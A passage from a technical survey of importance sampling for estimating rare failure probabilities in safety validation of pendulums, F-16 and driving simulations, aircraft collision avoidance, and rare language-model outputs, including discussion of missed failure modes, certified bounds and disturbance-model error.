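| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 6 | 3.3 |

Each method had 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials per system. The next table gives the average error and its scatter, with the average absolute error in brackets.

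| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | −39% ± 99% (81%) | +15% ± 36% (28%) | +30% ± 55% (54%) | +39% ± 88% (74%) |
| Cross-entropy | −54% ± 5% (53%) | −22% ± 11% (22%) | −18% ± 50% (26%) | +63% ± 175% (113%) |
| Policy gradient | −41% ± 28% (47%) | −26% ± 55% (41%) | −91% ± 10% (91%) | −91% ± 45% (94%) |
| Delecki and colleagues | −4% ± 6% (6%) | −2% ± 13% (9%) | −5% ± 27% (18%) | +6% ± 10% (9%) |

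The cross-entropy result for the pendulum was 54% too low, with a scatter of only 5%. Its proposal used the same distribution of torques at every pendulum angle and pushed in only one direction, so it sampled falls to one side and missed the other half of the failure probability. The ten estimates agreed closely because each was a fairly precise estimate of the same half. Plain Monte Carlo was 39% too low on average, but its scatter over ten trials was 99%, so this error could easily be chance.

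The learned proposal pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so a single network sampled falls in both directions. In the aircraft test, the cross-entropy proposal favoured intruders below the other aircraft, while the learned one sampled intruders both above and below it. On the F-16, the learned proposal increased the error in the sensed roll angle just before the system began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

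The average errors of the new method are about as small as this benchmark can measure. Each "true" probability came from ten million plain runs, which would contain about 200 to 660 failures, so it has a relative error of 4% to 7%. The scatter of the method's estimates is more informative. Plain simulation would need roughly 14 million runs to match it for the pendulum, 1.5 million for the F-16, 1 million for the crosswalk and 600,000 for collision avoidance. The method therefore needed about 12 to 280 times fewer runs, including those used for training. None of the systems had a failure probability below 10⁻⁵, because checking a much rarer failure by plain simulation would have taken too many runs.

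### Braking that fails only after many misses

Long runs are hardest when a failure requires many unlikely disturbances in a row. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) simulated a car driving 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h. When the car in front brakes, a camera-based detector has to recognise it in time. Simulated images are too unrealistic to test the detector directly, so they trained a small network to predict how often the detector misses real vehicles, given their distance, type and visibility. At every step, the simulation drew a detection or a miss using the predicted rate.

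The study compared a naive proposal distribution, which gave the detector a 50% chance of missing the vehicle at every step, with a learned one that depended on the distance between the cars.

| Proposal | Crashes in 100 runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Learned | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Runs under the naive proposal crashed more often, but its estimate was about 10³³ times lower. It added missed detections while the cars were still far apart, which made the runs far less likely without helping to cause the crash. The learned proposal kept the normal detection rate at safe distances and lowered it only as the gap closed. Its estimate had a standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude. There was no reference value to compare it with, and such a small number also depends on assuming that misses in successive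 frames are independent given the state.

To train the proposal, Innes and Ramamoorthy raised the importance weights to the power 0.1, because the raw weights differed so much that a few runs would have dominated every update. They used the raw weights for the final estimate.

### Controlling traffic only at dangerous moments

Most moments in ordinary driving have no bearing on a crash, so the traffic simulation in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) draws only the critical variables from a biased distribution and leaves the rest as they are in natural traffic. At uncritical moments p and q are equal, so their ratio is 1 and doesn't change the weight.

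Following the disturbance model at all but the critical steps can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In the earlier example, a mismatch of half a standard deviation at each of 200 steps required about 7 × 10¹⁰ runs before the estimates became meaningful. If only ten of those steps are critical, the same rule gives about 3.5 runs.

Feng, Sun and colleagues used the same principle to train the surrounding traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because uneventful steps vastly outnumber the few that lead to a crash. They trained the networks that choose the manoeuvres only on safety-critical data (Michigan Engineering, 2023), which is why they call the method dense.

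Feng and colleagues report that their trained traffic made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. This can't be compared directly with the 12- to 280-fold reductions on Delecki's benchmark, because the possible gain grows as failures become rarer and because the driving tests avoid biasing the many moments when nothing dangerous can happen.

The tests also included a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. As the car drove, its software received simulated vehicles as if they were nearby. The importance weight can still be computed because the car's own response cancels out of it and the tester knows the probabilities of the simulated traffic's moves. Using a real car removes errors in the simulated steering and brakes, but the estimate still depends on the traffic model. *Adaptive Testing Environment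 Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense learning to adaptive tests, and its crash rate is also a probability under the model of natural traffic.

The approach relies on a rule to identify critical moments. If a type of crash starts in apparently harmless moments that the rule does not flag, the simulation leaves those moments unchanged. The estimate remains unbiased, but that type of crash is as rare in the test as it is on the road.

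### A language model altered to fail

A language model generates text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it computes from the preceding text. These draws serve as the disturbances, and their probabilities are known exactly. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces a given kind of rare output from a fixed prompt.

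Their proposal is a copy of the model with altered parameters. They train it to increase

(surrogate score) − λ × (divergence from the original model)

The surrogate score guides the copy towards the rare event even before any sampled text contains it. When the event is a particular word appearing, the score is the average log-probability that the copy assigns to that word at each position. The divergence is the KL divergence from the copy's token probabilities to the original's, summed over the text. It discourages the copy from producing the word in ways that would be very unusual for the original. The algorithm raises λ when the effective sample size falls below a target. After 300 training rounds, the researchers freeze the copy, draw fresh texts and apply exact importance weights.

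The probabilities of the chosen events could be checked by another method. For each text sampled from the original model, this method added up the target word's probability at every position up to and including its first appearance. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability that the word appears in a text, and even texts without the word contribute to the estimate. For the rarest words, these reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%.

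The tests covered 319 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. One group consisted of words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2. For this group, the method needed about 1,100 texts after training to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the reference, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the method used about 950 times less computation. Cross-entropy searches gave no measurable gain on these events.

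Estimates were much less accurate with a sample of only 128 texts, where the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of about 15 for words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. The gains were also smaller when a text had to contain three words in any order. For the rarest such event, with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, the method needed one-eleventh as much computation as plain sampling. For the most common, with a probability of 0.66%, it needed about 150 times as much because of the training.

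The reference values also revealed a flaw in mean squared relative error, the usual measure of accuracy. For one word with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure the improvement over plain sampling was larger for that word than for any other. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81, so the measure can give a low error to a method that misses most of the probability. Yang and colleagues therefore measured errors in powers of ten and counted an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

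These words stand in for real failures, such as an agent deleting important data. The formula that provides the reference values makes importance sampling unnecessary for single words, but most real failures have no such formula. A tester would also have to invent a surrogate score that covers every important way the failure can happen.

### What each method needs

Except for the language-model method, which needs the model's parameters, all these methods can treat the system under test as a black box. But they need more access than the early ACAS X searches, which controlled only random seeds, because reweighting a failure requires knowing the disturbances and their densities.

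| Method | Access to the system | Probabilities needed | Longest test with a reference value | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, importance sampling | Observe the state and set each disturbance | Disturbance model | 10 steps | Both sides of the runway, but only the likeliest failure from each start |
| NASA, Markov chain | Set the disturbances and measure the distance to failure | Disturbance model, up to a constant factor | 5 steps | One in the test of probability |
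| Policy gradient | Observe the state and set each disturbance | Disturbance model | 200 steps, with an average error of −91% | Two, with two proposals |
| Delecki and colleagues | Observe the state and set each disturbance | Disturbance model | 200 steps, with an average error of +6% | Two, with one network |
| Feng and colleagues | Control the surrounding traffic | Model of natural traffic | Not comparable, since only critical moments affect the weight | Those that begin at moments marked as critical |
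| Yang and colleagues | Read and alter the model's parameters | The model's own token probabilities | 50 tokens | Many positions for one word; less efficient for several words in any order |

Delecki and colleagues have the best evidence for a black-box system with long runs and more than one failure mode. But the two modes in their tests were nearly symmetrical, with a fall to the left much like a fall to the right. A system with one common failure mode and one rare, hard-to-reach mode would be a harder test, because the rare mode may never come up during training.

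## When is an unbiased estimate badly wrong without warning?

If a proposal almost never produces one of the failure modes, almost every estimate leaves out that mode's probability. The estimate can then be far too low even when the disturbance model is exactly right, and the reported error does not show this. In the pendulum test, estimates that covered falls to only one side were about half the true value, but an estimate can be much further off.

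### A missed failure mode

If the system in the normal example now fails when the sensor error X is above 4 or below −3, the two failure modes have probabilities of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.35 × 10⁻³ respectively, so μ is 1.38 × 10⁻³. A tester who knows only about the failures above 4 centres the proposal on 4, as before. About half of 10,000 runs fail, and the estimate comes out near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a reported relative standard error of about 2%, although the true probability is 44 times as high.

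The estimator is still unbiased. A draw from this proposal falls below −3 about once in 780 billion runs, and its weight then averages about a billion. Multiplying that average weight by the chance of such a draw gives 1.35 × 10⁻³, exactly the missing probability. Nearly every repetition of the 10,000-run test gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 44. About one repetition in 78 million includes a draw below −3 and gives an absurd estimated probability of at least 48,000.

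A proposal centred on the most likely failure, at −3, would have missed only about 2% of μ. But a search for that failure can stop at a local maximum, and with many disturbances the most likely failure may lie in a mode that contains little of the failure probability.

### The underestimation theorem

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. Their system fails when a standard normal X is above γ or below −kγ, where k lies between 0 and 3, and the tester centres the proposal on γ. The example has γ = 4 and k = 0.75. They make failures rarer by raising γ, and let the number of runs n grow as some power of γ. The theorem has two parts:

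- The true relative variance grows exponentially with γ.
- The estimate nevertheless settles near the probability of exceeding γ alone, and the relative variance that the tester calculates from the runs very probably grows no faster than a power of γ.

The proof that the estimate settles on the wrong value first bounds the chance that any run reaches the missed mode. This chance is at most n times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (k + 1)γ, which shrinks much faster than n grows. If no run reaches the missed mode, the method estimates only the probability of exceeding γ, and the proposal is well suited to that. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average falls far from its expected value, the estimate is then likely to be close to that probability. In the example with 10,000 runs, the proof gives at least a 94% chance that the estimate is within 10%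 of the wrong value.

The true variance is so large because it depends on the squared weights. In the next table, the second mode moves while the proposal stays centred on 4. With 10,000 runs, the tester would report an error of about 2% in every row.

| Second mode begins at | True μ | Typical estimate | True relative variance per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second mode | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 |
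| −12 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| −5 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| −4 | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| −3 | 1.38 × 10⁻³ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10¹² |

Even the true variance would be a poor guide to which estimates are wrong. With the second mode at −5, the variance is enormous, but the typical estimate is less than 1% too low. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* discusses a similar case, where comparing variances would favour plain Monte Carlo even though a proposal centred on the likelier mode often does better in practice. The estimate is seriously wrong only when the missed mode holds much of the probability, which here requires k to be about 1 or less.

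Arief and colleagues also found the problem in a test with two random inputs and two failure modes, where the failure probability was as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal gave estimates that were consistently about 50% too low, with a reported error mostly below 5%. Subset simulation estimates were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two components did well, but the researchers knew there were two modes. With more modes, the underestimate can be larger. In *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026), a proposal aimed at one of four symmetrical modes gave a quarter of the true probability, again with a small reported error.

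### Why the usual checks miss it

Suppose one system fails only above 4 and another also fails below −3. If a tester gives both systems the same 10,000 draws from the proposal centred on 4, the results will differ only if a draw falls below −3. The lowest draw will usually be a little above zero, and one will fall below −3 in only about one in 78 million repetitions of the test. In all other repetitions, every statistic calculated from the runs will be the same for both systems, including the sample variance, the effective sample size and the largest weight's share of the total. The effective size of the failing runs will be about 1,800 for both.

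The relative standard error that a tester calculates from the sample variance also cannot exceed 100%, which it reaches when a single run contributes the whole estimate. In the example, the true relative standard error is about two million per cent. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that approximating the variance is usually harder than estimating the original quantity.

According to *Logarithmic Accuracy*, a poor proposal with too few runs either produces no failures or estimates the probability of a smaller event, which consists of the failures the proposal can reach in that many runs. In the example, this smaller event is the mode above 4. The KL divergence from the failure distribution to the proposal is about 27 nats, so by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule the estimate starts to become meaningful only at around 5 × 10¹¹ runs.

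### An exact condition for convergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule leaves a range of sample sizes around e^L undecided. In their 2026 paper on consistency, Beh and colleagues close this gap. They consider a sequence of problems in which failures may become rarer and the number of disturbances may grow, and they prove that the ratio of the estimate to μ tends to 1 if and only if

w(τ)/(nμ) tends to 0 for a trajectory τ drawn from the failure distribution

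A single failure τ would add w(τ)/(nμ) times μ to the estimate. This multiple must become negligible for the failures that happen in operation, including those unlike any the proposal has produced. In the example, nearly 98% of operational failures lie below −3, and any one of them would add at least 35 million times μ to an estimate based on 10,000 runs.

A tester cannot check this condition without knowing the failure distribution. Beh and colleagues also show that observing many failures does not guarantee an accurate estimate. A plain Monte Carlo estimate converges whenever the expected number of failures grows without limit, but this is necessary and not sufficient for importance sampling. The tester in the example saw about 5,000 failures and still got an inaccurate estimate.

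When disturbances are normal and there is a single failure region with a flat boundary, the estimate from the best normal proposal provably converges as the number of runs grows, however slowly it grows and however quickly the failure probability μ shrinks. Plain simulation needs many more than 1/μ runs. In practice the tester has to learn the direction in which failures lie, and the divergence grows without limit if the learned direction does not approach the true one. Whether other shapes of failure region allow the same improvement is an open question.

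### Keeping some ordinary runs

Kim and colleagues' safeguard of drawing a fixed share of the runs from the disturbance model is called a *defensive mixture*. With a share of 10%, the mixture's density is everywhere at least a tenth of the disturbance model's density, so no weight can exceed 10.

In the example, about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs now come from the disturbance model, and on average 1.35 of them fall below −3. The chance that at least one does is 74%. Each run that does adds about 0.001 to the estimate, so the most likely results are as follows.

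| Runs below −3 | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.00103 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.00203 |
| 3 or more | 15% | 0.003 or more |

These estimates are still poor, but the tester gets a warning in about three cases out of four. A single failure with a weight of 10 reduces the effective sample size of the failing runs from about 1,800 to about 1.

Including ordinary runs adds little to the total if the proposal is good. With only the mode above 4, a 10% error takes about 510 runs instead of 450. If the proposal has missed the main mode, the same error takes about 700,000 runs, compared with 72,000 for plain simulation, because only a tenth of the runs are useful. The ordinary runs also protect only against missing failures that plain simulation could have found. If the missed mode had a probability of 10⁻⁷, the 1,000 ordinary runs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching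 it.

### Searching several times

A tester can also repeat the search from different starting points. Ten independent searches will all miss a particular mode about 3% of the time if each has a 30% chance of finding it, but 99% of the time if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Agreement among the results is therefore weak evidence that the searches found every mode.

Disagreement between searches is more informative than agreement. If one search settles on 4 and another on −3, their estimates will be 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.35 × 10⁻³, which differ by a factor of more than 40. Averaging the two would give half the true probability. The tester should instead draw from an equal mixture of the two proposals and calculate every weight from the mixture's density. About 740 runs then give an error of 10%. In the test with four modes, the estimate from a mixture that covered all of them stayed within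 2% of the true value.

### A guaranteed bound for a black box

Capped weights also make it possible to calculate an upper limit on μ that holds with a chosen confidence. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one from a result known as the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

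where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. The bound requires independent runs from a fixed proposal, but no knowledge of how the system works. It remains valid if the proposal has missed a failure mode.

Suppose the defensive mixture in the example produces no run below −3. The estimate is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the 95% upper limit is 0.0086, which is above the true 0.0014. Almost all of the limit comes from the last term, which allows for failures that the runs have not reached. Plain simulation would do better here, since its 10,000 runs would contain about 14 failures and give an upper limit of about 0.0022.

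At 95% confidence, the last term also keeps the bound above about 8.6W/N, and W is always at least 1. The rule of three gives 3/N for plain runs without a failure, so this bound can never be lower than the one from a failure-free plain test of the same size. The bound is useful mainly when failures are common enough for plain simulation to find many of them, because a good proposal then reduces the remaining uncertainty.

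In one published test, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights, and about 1.37% of its starting conditions led to a violation. Dietrich and colleagues drew 85% of a million runs from the original distribution and the rest from a region where they had learned to expect failures. With 99.9999% confidence, their upper limit on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation. Their limit was still above the reference value of 1.37%, even though the learned region had left out some of the failures.

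A better formula cannot remove the need for many runs. If the possible disturbances are divided into a million regions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, any 10,000 runs leave at least 990,000 regions untested. If two systems differ only in one untested region, where one always fails and the other never does, they give the same test results although their failure probabilities differ by 10⁻⁶. To certify that μ is below 10⁻⁶ with 10,000 runs, a tester has to know something about how the system's behavior in the untested regions relates to its behavior in the tested ones.

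### What knowledge of the structure adds

Arief and colleagues say that an estimator has an *efficiency certificate* if the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows no faster than some power of ln(1/μ). Reducing μ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ triples this logarithm. If the power is 2, the number of runs needed grows ninefold, compared with a millionfold for plain simulation.

For normal disturbances, they prove that a mixture has this certificate if it includes a component at every *dominating point*. A dominating point is the most likely failure in its part of the failure region. Each part must lie entirely beyond a flat surface through its dominating point, and together the parts must contain every failure. In the example, the dominating points are 4 and −3. A mixture that omits one loses the certificate, and a tester with only black-box access cannot directly check whether the list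 is complete.

Their method, Deep-PrAE, gets around this by assuming that failures are *monotone*. This means that if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as extreme in every component does too. For example, if the truck stops safely when the car ahead brakes at 3 and then 4 metres per second squared, it must also stop safely when both values are lower. One safe run therefore certifies a whole block of milder disturbances. The method has four steps:

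1. Simulate a first batch of runs, many of them close to failure.
2. Mark as safe everything milder than one of the safe runs. The remaining region must contain every failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the marked region.
4. Find the dominating points of the network's failure region, and use a mixture centred on them to estimate that region's probability.

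The network's failure region contains the real one, so the result is an upper bound on μ, apart from a small sampling error. The last step needs no further simulation. The network simplifies the boundary. In a test with one car following another for 60 seconds, the network's failure region had 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the region that step 2 left unmarked. The same reasoning gives a lower bound, because everything more extreme than a failing run also fails. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) combines the two bounds into an interval for μ.

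The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. If the tester in the example assumed that only large positive errors cause failures, the certified "upper bound" could be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 44 times too low. In the car-following test, the evidence for monotonicity was a set of plots of simulated crashes, which covered pairs drawn from five of the 15 disturbances. The following car controlled its speed with a simple formula. More complicated software may behave differently, and most of the eight autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested lacked properties of this kind.

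Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be loose. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) compared it with Deep IS, a version that gives up the guarantee. Deep IS uses the neural network only to choose the proposal, then runs the real system to see which draws fail. One test used a vehicle with one car cutting in ahead and another following closely behind, and the other used a traffic-sign classifier with random noise added to its images. The table shows each result as a multiple of a reference value from plain simulation.

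| Method | Guarantee | Cut-in | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-PrAE | Upper bound if failures are monotone | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| Deep-PrAE with repeated rounds of learning | Upper bound if failures are monotone | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Deep IS | None | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The close agreement for Deep IS is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the reference values came from a million plain runs. At a crash probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, these would contain only some 20 crashes and have a relative error of about 22%. The sign classifier's errors were rarer still, so its reference value is based on only a handful of failures. The search for the classifier's dominating points also stopped after the first 100, which took 72 hours to find, although there were many more. By the underestimation theorem, a proposal that misses dominating points can underestimate the failure probability.

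Which of the two versions to use depends on the decision being made. An upper bound that is five times too high may still show that a vehicle meets a safety limit, but it cannot be used to rank two vehicles whose failure probabilities differ by a factor of two.

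## What if the assumed disturbances are not the real ones?

A confidence limit on μ accounts for random variation in the simulated draws, but not for differences between the disturbance model and real conditions. If the model is wrong, more runs bring the estimate closer to the failure probability under that model, which may be far from the system's failure probability in operation. The model can be wrong even if nobody is trying to make the system fail, for example because the engineers had too few measurements or fitted the wrong kind of distribution.

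### Sampling error and model error

*Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) separates simulation error, which comes from the limited number of runs, from input error, which comes from estimating the random inputs. For a failure probability, simulation error is the sampling error and input error is the model error.

In the normal example, the system fails when a sensor error with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 4, and 450 well-chosen runs are enough to estimate μ to within about 10%. Suppose the engineers estimated that standard deviation from 50 measurements, which typically gives an error of about 10%. If the real value is 0.9, the failure probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, and if it is 1.1, the probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. A million more runs would not narrow this 31-fold range. With 5,000 measurements, the typical error in the standard deviation would fall to 1%, and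 the resulting error in μ would be less than 20%.

The probabilities of rarer failures are more sensitive to errors in the disturbance model. If a normally distributed disturbance with mean zero has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, it is 4.4 times as likely to exceed 4 and 25 times as likely to exceed 6.

More measurements don't help if the engineers fit the wrong family of distributions, as *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) points out. Suppose the sensor is in a bad state 1% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3. A normal distribution fitted to unlimited data would have a standard deviation of 1.04 and give a failure probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 16 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the bad state.

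Data can also come from the wrong conditions. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their recordings of highway traffic do not show how people drive around automated vehicles. Recording more of the same traffic would not provide that information.

### Reweighting stored runs

A tester who doubts the disturbance model doesn't always have to simulate again. Let p′ be a different disturbance model and μ′ the failure probability under it. If the tester has stored the disturbances from each run and their densities under the proposal q, then

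estimate of μ′ = (1/N) Σ F(τᵢ) p′(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ)

Changing the assumed distribution of disturbances changes only the weights, because the same disturbances still produce the same run. Reweighting the 450 runs drawn for a standard deviation of 1 to a standard deviation of 1.1 gives an estimate with a relative error of about 9%, slightly lower than that of the original estimate.

This means that measuring model error takes little computation. The tester can resample the original measurements at random, refit the disturbance model, reweight the stored runs, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the limited measurements affect the estimate, provided the family of distributions is right.

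Reweighting fails when the stored runs don't include the failures that are most likely under the new model. Suppose the system also fails below −6. Under the original model this adds only 10⁻⁹ to μ, so a proposal centred on 4 can safely leave it out. If the real sensor reads 2 too low on average, the probability of a failure below −6 is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and that of a failure above 4 is only 10⁻⁹. The stored runs contain only failures above 4, so the reweighted estimate is about 32,000 times too low, even though its reported error is about 12%.

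The new model can also have heavier tails than the proposal. In the normal example, the reweighted estimate has infinite variance once the new standard deviation exceeds 1.41. Owen notes this danger for importance sampling in general.

Small errors in the assumed disturbances also add up over a long run. Changing a standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 moves the distribution by 0.0097 nats. For 200 independent disturbances the total is 1.9 nats, and Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives a threshold of about 7 ordinary runs. The F-16 test had six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 disturbances. If they all changed this way, the threshold would be about 110,000 runs, even for a common event.

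Finally, reweighting cannot account for a disturbance that is missing from the simulations. If every simulated pilot responds after exactly five seconds, those runs cannot be reweighted to estimate how often the system would fail with slower pilots.

### How much can a small model error change μ?

A tester who doesn't know the real disturbance distribution may still be able to bound how far it is from the assumed one. That bound limits μ′, the real failure probability.

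Suppose that at every step the real density of any disturbance is at most 1.1 times the assumed density. A trajectory's density is a product over its steps, so over 50 steps a trajectory can be at most 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely as assumed. The same limit applies to the sum over all failing trajectories, so the real failure probability μ′ is at most 117μ, where μ is the probability under the assumed disturbances. If the estimate of μ is 10⁻⁶, μ′ could be as high as 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Over 200 steps the factor is about 2 × 10⁸, which puts the limit above 1, so it no longer constrains μ′.

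The factor of 117 is possible. If a drone crashes only when the wind blows from the left at all 50 steps, and the real chance of wind from the left at each step is 55% instead of the assumed 50%, crashes are about 117 times as likely as estimated. If only ten particular steps affect the outcome, the factor is at most 2.6.

This limit doesn't apply to a normal distribution whose real standard deviation is larger than assumed, because the ratio of the densities grows without limit for extreme values. KL divergence can handle that case. Treat each run as the flip of a coin that lands on "fail" with probability μ′ in reality and μ in the model. Ignoring everything else about the run can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the coins is no larger than the divergence between the full distributions:

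μ′ ln(μ′/μ) + (1 − μ′) ln((1 − μ′)/(1 − μ)) ≤ D(real‖assumed)

Let μ be 10⁻⁶ and the right-hand side 0.01 nats. With μ′ = 1.57 × 10⁻³, the first term is 0.0116 and the second is −0.0016, which add up to 0.01. The real failure probability could therefore be about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or 1,600 times the estimate.

| Divergence of real from assumed distribution (nats) | Highest possible μ′ when μ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
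| 0.0001 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻² |

To guarantee that μ′ is at most ten times μ, the tester would have to know that the divergence is below 0.000014 nats. These divergences are for whole trajectories, so an error of 0.01 nats at each of 50 independent steps adds up to 0.5 nats, which allows a μ′ of 5%. The bound also depends on the order of the distributions in the divergence. If the tester knows only that D(assumed‖real) is 0.01 nats, μ′ could be as high as 1%.

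In the worst case, every failing trajectory is about 1,600 times as likely as assumed and every safe one is 0.16% less likely. This would be hard to notice in real data, since 300 real runs would have only a 38% chance of including a failure. Ordinary errors usually raise the failure probability less. For example, if a system fails when a single normal disturbance passes a threshold and μ is 10⁻⁶, a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 also gives a divergence of about 0.01 nats, but raises the failure probability to only about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The limit of 1.6 × 10⁻³ is therefore the largest failure probability that the divergence alone allows, rather than a prediction.

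### Variable pilots and imperfect altimeters

Research on aircraft collision avoidance gives an idea of how much such assumptions matter. Validation studies have mostly simulated each encounter once, with perfect sensors and pilots who respond in a standard way. Analysts allow for altimeter errors afterwards by adding a random error to the vertical distance at which the aircraft passed. The stress tests of ACAS X also used simulated pilots who responded after a fixed delay.

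Sybert Stroeve of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre included the errors in the simulation instead. His 2023 paper, *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, compared TCAS with a development version of ACAS Xa, the form of ACAS X for large commercial aircraft. He generated sets of 50,000 encounters that would lead to a near mid-air collision if nobody intervened, and ran each encounter 20 times with different random errors. The next table shows the effect of altimeter errors when both pilots respond in the standard way.

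| Encounters | System | Conventional estimate | Errors simulated | Conventional estimate too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | TCAS | 1.96 × 10⁻³ | 2.07 × 10⁻³ | 5.3% |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 4.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 38.8% |
| Changes in vertical speed | TCAS | 1.63 × 10⁻³ | 1.76 × 10⁻³ | 7.4% |
| Changes in vertical speed | ACAS Xa | 1.32 × 10⁻³ | 1.59 × 10⁻³ | 17.0% |
| Both | TCAS | 3.65 × 10⁻³ | 3.86 × 10⁻³ | 5.4% |
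| Both | ACAS Xa | 3.66 × 10⁻³ | 4.04 × 10⁻³ | 9.4% |

When both aircraft flew straight, almost no near mid-air collisions occurred with either method. The largest percentage is the least certain because it is based on 66 near mid-air collisions in a million runs.

Both methods used the same distribution of altimeter errors. The conventional method goes wrong because it assumes that an error of a few dozen feet changes the miss distance by about the same amount, when a small error can change the advice TCAS gives. In one run of an encounter where only one pilot responded to TCAS, the system told that pilot to level off and climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. In another run, with slightly different sensor errors, it told the pilot to descend faster, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart. Of the 20 runs of this encounter, 13 ended in a near mid-air collision.

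The conventional estimates were further off for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that the designers of ACAS Xa may have used such estimates to tune it, which would favour advice that looks good under them. He has no direct evidence for this, but the possibility is a reason to keep design and approval separate. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that an authority that uses the designers' own models cannot find the biases those models introduced.

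Pilot behaviour mattered much more than altimeter errors. Stroeve tried three models of how pilots respond to advisories, all with varying delay and strength of response. In the first, pilots always responded. In the second, each pilot had a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory but usually followed later ones. In the third, a pilot who ignored the first advisory ignored all the others. The table gives near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, with errors in all the sensors.

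| Encounters | System | Standard pilots | Always respond, with variation | May ignore the first advisory | May ignore every advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | TCAS | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12 | 111 |
| Straight flight | ACAS Xa | 0 | 0 | 14 | 103 |
| Turns | TCAS | 21 | 23 | 39 | 134 |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 0.5 | 3 | 31 | 119 |
| Changes in vertical speed | TCAS | 18 | 23 | 47 | 163 |
| Changes in vertical speed | ACAS Xa | 16 | 21 | 43 | 154 |
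| Both | TCAS | 39 | 46 | 76 | 195 |
| Both | ACAS Xa | 34 | 49 | 95 | 211 |

Replacing standard pilots with ones who may ignore every advisory adds between 103 and 177 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, while the two systems never differ by more than about 21 under the same pilot model. The choice of pilot model can also change which system looks safer. In encounters with both turns and changes in vertical speed, ACAS Xa does better than the other system with standard pilots but worse with all three kinds of variable pilots.

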